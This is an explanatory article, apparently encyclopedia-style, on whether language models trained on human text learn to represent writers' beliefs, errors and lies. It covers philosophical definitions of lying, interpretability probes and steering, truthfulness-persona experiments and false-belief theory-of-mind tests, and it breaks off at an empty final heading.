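# Whether language models trained on human text learn to model human minds, including their errors and lies

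## Beliefs, statements and how they come apart

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. People write what they believe, which is sometimes false, and they also write things they do not believe, to persuade someone, hide something or look better than they are. A program that learns to continue such writing may learn something about the minds that produced it. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study whether models keep track of what a person believes, whether they can predict what that person will say, true or not, and whether they pick up the same habits of saying false things.

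### From predicted text to an assistant

Developers first cut text into tokens, strings of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Next-token prediction is the task of guessing the token that follows a stretch of text. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens before it) over the whole body of text. The sum falls when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. After "The pollster asked whether I had voted, and I said", most of the probability might go to "yes" and "no", in proportions that depend on the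 earlier text.

In pretraining, a model does this task on books, news articles, computer code and web discussions. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforcing the replies they prefer. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that the standard procedure scores only the assistant's tokens and treats the user's words as context. Post-training therefore gives the model no direct signal about how other people talk.

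A persona is a character or type of speaker that a model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it by what persists across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. They also predict the next words, which is why training a model to predict text might lead it to model minds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant that users talk to as one such character, which post-training selects and refines, and distinguishes it from the network that writes it. Attributing beliefs and goals to the character is as harmless as attributing them to a character in a novel, but attributing them to the network is contentious.

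### One answer, four states of mind

Three weeks after an election, a survey interviewer phones a woman named Dana and asks whether she voted. Dana says, "Yes, I voted." Beliefs and intentions are both relevant to her answer. A belief is right when it matches the world and wrong when it does not, so if Dana believes she voted but she stayed home, her belief is wrong. An intention is a commitment to bring something about. If Dana intended to vote but never did, her intention was unfulfilled, not mistaken. Philosophers describe beliefs as mind-fits-world and intentions as world-fits-mind. Most discussions of this contrast, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*, concern attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Intentions belong with desires but add a commitment to act.

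In the simplest case, Dana went to the polling station, remembers going and says that she went. The fact, her belief and her statement all agree.

She may also sincerely believe her false statement. *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2009) describes two ways this can happen. A person who usually votes may remember voting in an earlier election but get the date wrong. Or she may have thought about voting so definitely that she later mistakes the thought for the act, an error psychologists call source confusion.

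Dana could also be lying, if she knows she stayed at home and wants the interviewer to think she voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, in which a speaker lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. If Dana thinks her postal ballot is still in a drawer, but her husband has posted it, her "yes" is true and still a lie. A speaker can also deceive without lying. If Dana had answered, "The queue at my polling station went round the block", having seen it from the bus, she would have misled the interviewer with a true statement. The same definition applies to online questionnaires, since the encyclopedia counts false answers typed into a bank's machine as lies told to people through the machine.

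Philosophers dispute the last part of the definition. *Lying and Deception* reports that several now hold that lying needs no intention to deceive. Suppose Dana tells her sister "I voted," but her sister watched her spend the whole day on the sofa, and Dana doesn't expect to be believed. Under the traditional definition Dana has not lied, but these philosophers could say she has. The traditional definition is more useful for studying models of minds because it makes a lie depend on two mental states, what the speaker believes and what she wants the listener to believe.

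In the remaining case, Dana adjusts her answer to look good. People admire voting, and it is uncomfortable to admit to not having voted. *Psychological Threat and Turnout Misreporting* (Kuhn, Mellish and Vivyan, 2021) distinguishes two motives that psychologists find for such answers. Impression management is the attempt to look good to the interviewer, while self-deception protects the speaker's picture of herself. A self-deceiving non-voter may hear "Did you vote?" as something closer to "Are you the sort of person who votes?" and answer that question instead. If Dana clearly remembers missing the election and says yes to impress the interviewer, she is lying. But if she has slipped into answering a question about her identity, it is much less clear that she has said anything she believes to be false.

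Survey researchers use the word misreport for any answer about oneself or one's situation that departs from the facts. Democratic Audit's *Asking specific targeted questions can overcome misreporting and bring about greater accuracy* (2014) counts as misreporting both failures of memory and social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. The broad term is useful because the causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Holbrook and Krosnick report that 78 percent of respondents in the 1976 American National Election Study said they had voted, while official records confirmed a vote for only 61 percent. Comparing answers with records doesn't show what respondents believed. It can also count an honest voter's answer as a misreport, since officials mislay records and people register at other addresses.

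Feigning is a related kind of misreport in which someone claims symptoms or traits they do not have, usually for a reward such as compensation or a lighter sentence.

In writing about AI, "misalignment" usually means that a system's goals or behavior differ from what its developers or users want. Here, human misalignment means a gap between what a person believes, says and does, or between a person's conduct and the norms others expect them to keep. If Dana thinks voting is a duty, stays home and tells the interviewer she voted, she shows several of these gaps. If she mistakenly believes she voted, her statement still doesn't match what she did, but she is sincere.

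### Three claims about a model

Suppose a model reads a story in which Dana did not vote in an election but believes she did. Someone could claim that the model represents her belief, that it predicts what she will say, or that it makes the same kind of false report when it speaks for itself. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

To say that the model represents Dana's belief is to say that something inside it stands for that belief. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. First, the internal state R must carry information about the thing represented, z. This means that the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H measures uncertainty, is greater than zero, so learning either one reduces uncertainty about the other. Second, the system must be able to use that information. Third, using it must enable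 behaviour concerning z that survives small changes in circumstances. Fourth, R must help cause that behaviour. Carrying information is not enough by itself. A street map of Toronto still carries information about the city when its owner uses it to soak up spilled milk, but the owner is not using that information to get around.

A model could meet all four conditions and still predict Dana badly. Its internal state might reliably produce the right answer to "What does Dana believe?" but have no effect when the model writes the telephone call, so that the model has her say "no" because she in fact stayed at home. Predicting what the lying Dana will say from her beliefs alone is even harder. She knows she stayed at home, but the model must also account for her wish to be thought well of and estimate what the interviewer already knows.

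How well a model predicts people does not determine how it behaves. A novelist can write convincing liars and still be honest about money. Likewise, a model may give "yes" a high probability as the lying Dana's answer, while its assistant persona, asked by a user whether it ran a software test, truthfully says it did not. The difference between prediction and conduct matters most with a simulated respondent, a model told to answer a survey or an experiment as a described person would. When such a model writes "Yes, I voted" as Dana, the false statement is the character's, and the researcher who requested it is not deceived. Evidence about conduct has to come from cases where nobody has asked the model to play a part. Even then, the evidence is mainly about the assistant, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any agency beyond its characters.

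A model can also predict what Dana will say without tracking what she believes. If it has learned only that people asked about voting mostly say yes, it will predict her answer correctly in all four cases. Yetman makes the general point, that behaviour alone does not show whether there is an internal model behind it, with a driver named Maha. She is on her usual way home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she arrives with them. She may have used a map, in her head or on her phone, but she may also have tried every street in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead past the school. If she had failed, the cause might have been roadworks rather than the lack of a map.

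### Sally and Anne

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Its classic test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 for use with children. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version in 1985. In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

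The right answer is the basket. A child who reports only where the marble is will say the box, so the task separates knowing where the marble is from knowing where Sally thinks it is. The tester also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. Two variations help guard against shortcuts. In one, Sally watches the marble being moved, so the right answer changes to the box, which catches anyone who always names the first hiding place. In the other, the tester asks a second-order question, where Anne thinks Sally will look, which requires the child to work out what Anne believes about Sally's belief.

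When Dana is honestly mistaken about the ballot, she is in the same position as Sally with the marble, and what she will say follows from her belief rather than the facts. A lie adds a step. If Sally asks where the marble is and Anne, who wants to keep it, says "in the basket", Anne is trying to preserve Sally's false belief. Keller and Eisenmann relate that Wimmer and Perner took deception as a sign of theory of mind because the deceiver has to treat another person's wrong belief as a goal. Passing the Sally and Anne test does not require that step, so a model that passes it might still do poorly with liars.

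### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to investigate whether it represents Dana's belief or just guessed her answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a direction is a particular way for the numbers to change together.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from this activity. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activity by a fitted weight and adds up the results. The researcher collects the activity from many stories in which someone believes they voted and many in which someone knows they did not, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. If it sorts the new stories correctly, the activity contains information that separates the two kinds. Researchers call a direction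 that separates true statements from false ones a truth direction.

A probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the property. For example, if every character who believes she voted also leaves the house, a probe for that belief may instead detect leaving the house. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the model's activity, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be there in a form the probe cannot detect. Most importantly, the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later step, in which case it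 has no effect on what the model writes.

Patching tests whether a model uses information about a character's belief. Researchers run the model on two stories, one in which Dana believes she voted and one in which she knows she did not. They then copy a piece of internal activity from the first run into the second and check whether the model's prediction of Dana's answer changes. If it moves towards the prediction from the first run, the copied activity carried information that the model uses. The result applies only to the layer and token the researchers chose, and copying a large piece may carry over much besides the belief.

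Steering adds a direction to the model's activity instead of copying activity. Researchers often compute this direction, v, by taking the average activity over stories of one kind and subtracting the average over stories of the other kind. During a run, they replace the activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. If the push changes Dana's predicted answer in the expected way, the direction influences the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone, because a direction can encode a variable without controlling the choices that seem to depend on it. Barez and colleagues write that a direction found in one set of texts may not work in another, and that a push may disturb several features at once, so that the answer changes for the wrong reason. Successful steering is evidence that a direction affects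 the answer, but it does not explain how the model reaches that answer.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because networks often carry the same information in several places. Erasing one copy of the information about Dana's belief may change nothing even if the model had been using that copy. Yetman compares this to a house set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Both were causes, but the house would still have burned if only one of them had happened.

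An alarm that flags suspect statements needs only a readable signal, whether or not the model uses it. The claim that a model represents Dana's belief needs the intervention too. Intentions are harder still, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, for which independent information is often missing. This limits any attempt to detect lies with a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones but does not distinguish Dana's honest mistake from her lie.

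## Why predicting text rewards a model of its writers

Knowing who wrote a text would help a model predict it, because two people may finish the same sentence differently. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the works of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Training text rarely comes with a note about who wrote it or what the writer really thought, so a model trained on many writers has to infer the writer from the text itself. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that a single text is enough for the strongest recent models to identify the human or AI that wrote it.

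An author's beliefs are distinct from their style, so the argument that prediction also rewards a model of beliefs needs a different kind of example.

### A passage nobody would write

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) begins with a passage generated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died. The next sentence says it was her favourite food and she always made it for the narrator as a child. After her death, the narrator couldn't bring themselves to eat it. Each sentence is grammatical and believable by itself, but no one with a single set of memories would write all of them. A model that tracked the narrator's memories would have given the second sentence a low probability. It would also have been a better predictor of human text, because real writers seldom contradict themselves so quickly.

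Andreas describes how text comes about with a simple model of a writer. The writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, with probability p(I | B, D), and then produces an utterance U with probability p(U | I). Training text contains only the utterances. But the sentences of one document usually come from the same person, so the earlier ones are evidence about B and D, and B and D are evidence about the later ones. An ideal predictor would in effect compute

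p(next | text so far) = Σₐ p(next | a, text so far) · p(a | text so far),

where a runs over the possible authors. For example, Andreas imagines a text that starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people have written this, so a model can't rely on having seen the rest. It has to predict what else a person might believe if they believe that a root vegetable has feelings.

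To see whether a network would learn this by itself, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten propositions by one author, without a byline. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network wrote did not. Of all its articles, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. A probe on the network's activity halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. The network also used this information to write, producing A-type propositions 89 percent of the time when Andreas started it from the average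 activity for A-type articles.

Andreas describes two experiments that provide some evidence of the same kind from real text. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas (2021) changed a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory protocol from full to empty, and the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out.

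Andreas concludes that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the models write. Andreas calls the examples narrow slices, each useful for a specific task. It also doesn't follow that the encyclopedia network has beliefs of its own. It can write as an A-type or a B-type author, and its articles don't express a consistent view from one to the next.

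### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that text is the wrong kind of evidence for learning what its writers mean. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with a communicative intent i that it can evoke. Understanding someone means working out i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or the speaker's own imagination, and a system trained on form alone has encountered only e.

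Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages have had that reply before. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, since it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

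Any current assistant will give sensible advice about bears. That does not refute the argument, because developers now also train assistants on human feedback and often on images, which are more than form. This extra training does make the argument harder to test. In a cleaner version, a model trains on all the Java code on the internet but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller think it absurd to expect such a model to execute a program, because nothing in the code shows what running a program does. They concede that some code includes tests listing the correct outputs, but count these as a little information about the world mixed into the text.

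Much of Andreas's argument holds despite this objection. The encyclopedia network doesn't know what a cat is, but it has learned that an author who asserts certain propositions will assert certain others, which is a pattern within form. The octopus could learn similar patterns about the islanders, such as that one always expects a ship soon and the other never does. Bender and Koller themselves allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning" in form. Their objection does apply to the further claim that the network's internal state is about cats or ships in the way a person's belief is, but predicting what someone will say next may not require this.

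Other replies argue that the form of text contains more than critics allow. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that models do not understand language as a human listener does, but points out that people wrote the text while using language to deal with the world, so its marks are not arbitrary. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gives a mathematical example, which assumes that speakers try to be informative and avoid wasting words. Someone who has written "Dana bought a dachshund" will then seldom add "Dana bought a dog", because the reader already knows. If the assumption holds, the probabilities that an ideal model gives to pairs of sentences are enough to determine whether one sentence logically follows from another. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains that the result requires text from many speakers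 with different beliefs. It also depends on how well the assumption fits real writers, who do repeat themselves.

The objection has a newer form that puts a number on what is missing. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, consider a speaker who intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the words is

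H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is ambiguity that even a listener on the spot could not resolve, and the second is the information that the context would have added. Cheng and Cotterell prove that a larger sum lowers the limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone, however much text it has trained on. They tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer from the scene. Their theory gives a limit of about 93 percent for guessing the pronoun. The models they tried did little better than the 85 percent achieved by copying the pronoun when it is there and guessing "I" when it is not.

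Dana's "Yes, I voted" has the same problem, since she would use the same words whether she was honest, mistaken or lying. In the 1976 survey that Holbrook and Krosnick describe, about 22 percent of the yes answers came from people with no confirmed vote, if everyone with a confirmed vote said yes. The word "yes" then leaves about 0.76 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a vote on record, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. More training can't remove that uncertainty if the model sees only that word. A longer text may contain more of the context. If Dana has already written to her sister about a day on the sofa, a model that reads the letter has the information it needs to tell that her answer is false. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that form and meaning are closely linked in the cases where researchers such as Andreas have succeeded.

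*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's intention determines whether "bat" refers to an animal or to sports equipment, and that sentences from a system without intentions therefore mean nothing. Even if this is right about a model's own sentences, the model might still predict which kind of bat a human writer has in mind.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

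A predictor could usefully infer whether a writer tends to get things right. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Andreas reports that a model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. It answered 58 percent truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20 percent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the questions.

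In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) treat each source of text, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, as an agent with its own beliefs and style, and suppose that reliable agents resemble one another. They call a cluster of similar agents a persona, which here means a type of source, not the assistant character that developers shape in post-training. A model that places a source in the reliable cluster because of how it discusses vaccines could then predict that the source will also be right about the climate.

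To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and fitted a probe to its activity from before it began its answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of about 65 percent, better than random guessing but far from reliable. Since the answer did not exist yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, and they suggest it was the question's style or a false assumption in it. That fits the hypothesis, because a question in the style of a conspiracy forum is likely to get a conspiracy theorist's answer. But the result could also mean that loaded questions are just harder.

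Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. The training and test questions covered unrelated facts, so the model had not just learned more facts. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not help. However, "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, as the researchers acknowledge, so part of the gain may come from learning to say no. On a different set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31 percent. The evidence that unreliability spreads to new topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that reliability does.

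In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues used invented arithmetic so that they could control which agents were right about which operators. Each operator had a true reading and a false one. If the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, for example, a truthful agent applies the operator to 3 and 2 and gets 5, while an untruthful agent gets 1. Every equation started with a symbol for the agent that produced it. In one version of the training data, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about the rest, so there was no group of generally truthful agents. Both versions also included four agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and the researchers had the model complete these agents' equations for the fourth.

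In the version with a truthful type, the model gave true answers for the newcomer who had been right so far and false answers for the one who had been wrong. In the other version, it gave false answers even for the most truthful newcomer, because the agent most like that newcomer had been wrong about the fourth operator. The model generalised from similarity between sources, which leads to the truth only when truthful sources resemble one another. Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's activity just before it wrote either, whichever kind of agent was speaking. This suggests that the network computed both answers and then selected one to suit the agent.

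### What one hidden fact is worth

The persona hypothesis depends on reliable sources having something recognisable in common. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removes all such clues and keeps only the assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, which it calls the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

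Each training example is a sequence of four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are answers, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct answer, g(x). Before producing a sequence, the computer sets a variable T, hidden from the model, to 1 with probability ρ and to 0 otherwise. If T = 1, the source is truthful and both answers are correct. If T = 0, the computer picks each answer at random from the set A of all possible answers.

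Suppose a model has memorised all the correct answers and has been given x, y and x′. If it ignores T, its best prediction gives the correct answer g(x′) a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and every other answer (1 − ρ)/|A|. When there are very many possible answers, the probability of the correct one is close to ρ. If the model has inferred T, it can predict better by giving g(x′) a probability of 1 when the source is truthful and every answer 1/|A| when the source is untruthful.

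The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, in bits. On a truthful sequence, working out T reduces the loss from −log₂ ρ to zero. On an untruthful one, it reduces the loss from log₂|A| − log₂(1 − ρ) to log₂|A|. Truthful sequences make up a share ρ of the data, so the average saving is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ, or the uncertainty about T itself. The first answer makes T easy to infer. A wrong y proves that T = 0, and a correct one makes T = 1 almost certain, because a random pick from hundreds of answers is rarely right.

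| Share of truthful sequences, ρ | Bits saved on a truthful sequence | Bits saved on an untruthful sequence | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

If most text is truthful, the average gain from tracking the source is small, but the gain on the rare untruthful sequences is large. At ρ = 0.99, about four fifths of the total gain comes from the one sequence in a hundred that is untruthful, where a model that ignores T gives the actual answer a hundredth of the probability it should. If every source were truthful, tracking the source would gain nothing. The experiments roughly follow this pattern. As Ravfogel and colleagues raised ρ, their networks took longer to separate true sequences from false ones, but still did so at 0.999. At exactly 1, the fully trainable networks did not separate them, although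 a simplified network with fixed attention did.

This applies to real models only if real text has the same regularity. Ravfogel and colleagues checked 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were of events that did not happen. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of this kind 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 percent, about twice as high. This clustering is only indirect evidence that some writers are less reliable than others, because an accurate report on a cancelled summit also mentions several events that did not happen.

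### Facts first, sources later

The networks learned in two phases. In a typical run with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches. At that point it gave the correct answer with near certainty even after a false statement. A probe began to distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct answer when the first statement was false.

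Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in the simplest network. When the network reaches x′, it combines what it has stored about x and y. It adds the answer it has memorised for x and subtracts the answer that appeared. The two cancel out if they match, and otherwise both remain. The network then rescales its activity to a fixed overall size, a step called layer normalisation. After a true statement, little is left over from x and y, so the memorised answer for x′ takes up more of the total and the prediction is confident. After a false statement, the leftover answers reduce that share, making the prediction less confident. The rescaling also creates a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from false at the first answer in this network.

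They then looked for similar behaviour in models trained on ordinary text. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, completed simple statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A probe separated true statements from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy, and steering the model's activity towards the true side tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements. The hypothesis predicts these results, but a model that has just read several wrong answers may also continue the pattern without representing anything about their source.

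Ravfogel and colleagues also tracked the process in Pythia-6.9B, a model for which the research group EleutherAI released copies from throughout training. After 1,000 steps, the model completed almost none of the facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true did no better than chance. By step 20,000, the model completed 66 percent correctly and the probe scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When training ended at step 143,000, the figures were 88 percent and 0.83. The phases came in roughly the same order as in the toy model, but they overlapped. The researchers found no sign that normalisation produced the truth direction in Pythia, so large models probably develop one in some other way.

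### Frequent answers and selective liars

In the toy model, the "true" answer is just the one paired most often with its subject in training. If most of the training text repeated a popular myth, the network would memorise the myth and treat the few sources that contradicted it as unreliable.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models prefer correct answers when frequency does not favour them. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59 percent of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all the possible errors. Copying the frequencies would have given 50 percent. When the errors all followed one consistent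 false rule, the preference disappeared in nearly every version of the experiment. When the false rule also outnumbered the true one by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. Many human misconceptions are consistent in this way, with many people making the same mistake for the same reason.

A source's reliability is also a very small part of a mind. When T = 0, the answers are random, but mistaken people and liars don't answer at random, and T doesn't distinguish between them. T also applies to a whole sequence, whereas most liars are selective. Dana may give her correct name, age and address before falsely saying that she voted, and a model that had inferred from those answers that she was truthful would be more likely to predict her last answer incorrectly.

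## Tests of whether models track beliefs and intentions

If predicting text rewards modeling the writer's mind, a language model may also be able to follow what the people in a story believe and intend. Psychologists already had tests of this ability for children, such as the Sally and Anne task, and researchers have given them to language models since 2023. The models soon passed, and much of the later research examines what passing means.

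### The bag of popcorn

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 tasks of two types. Some were versions of the Sally and Anne test. In the others, a label misleads someone. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. The model must then complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. In a version where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 percent.

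Kosinski reported that the first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40 percent of the tasks, which is comparable to a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, matching six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 did as well as nine-year-olds. Nobody had trained these models to reason about minds, so Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

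Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of the stories so that the character no longer had a reason to be wrong. In one version, the bag was made of transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that she believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read (98 percent), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97 percent), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87 percent).

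Another variation kept the events the same but asked about a different person. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 percent probability to the basket, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. A model would make this error if it had learned from many similar stories that people look for things where they aren't. The spacing of the text could also change the answer. Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also misled the model about which snack Sam was delighted to find, but later traced that failure to an accidental double space in the story. With a single space, the model correctly favoured popcorn.

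Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks.

Kosinski also made the tests much stricter. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has eight stories. One is the original false-belief story, and three are close copies in which Sam's belief is true because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The other four repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model answers two questions about each story, one about the contents and one about Sam's belief,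 and solves the task only if all 16 answers are right. Choosing between the two snacks at random would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. A model that always assumes Sam is wrong, or always repeats the label, would also fail.

On the revised tasks, the November 2022 model that had matched nine-year-olds solved only 20 percent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds. It also gave the right answer 99.6 percent of the time on the story in which the cousin tells Sam about the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had failed Ullman's very similar story about a trusted friend.

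Models may struggle with the transparent bag for a reason that has little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story one step at a time and found that models often failed to make the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly. This would help explain why GPT-4 passed Kosinski's version, which states that Sam looks inside. It doesn't explain every failure, because GPT-3.5 still chose the wrong glass container for the cat after Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room.

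Kosinski's controls rule out the simplest shortcuts but not all of them. A model might have learned, for example, that stories in which someone "looks inside" usually continue one way and stories in which someone only "reads the label" continue another. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for the kind of evidence that researchers who study animal minds collect, which would exclude such learned associations.

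### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes to the stories wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people. GPT models did as badly as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. They may have followed the familiar script of such stories, or not thought about what a transparent container lets someone see. Since most adults can attribute beliefs to others, the altered stories must also test something else. A model's failure on one of them is good evidence against belief tracking only if people reliably pass it.

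Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 2023, running each test in 15 separate chats. On the unaltered stories, all three models were almost perfect at predicting where a character would look for a moved object, as were the human participants. The published stories may well have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also wrote new ones with the same logic, and the models did just as well. Other researchers wrote a larger test from scratch in 2024, and Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on all of the test's tasks.

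The dispute is partly about what a score measures. Hu, Sosa and Ullman review the conflicting results in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) and argue that many tests fail to distinguish performing a task from having the ability behind it.

### What language statistics do and do not explain

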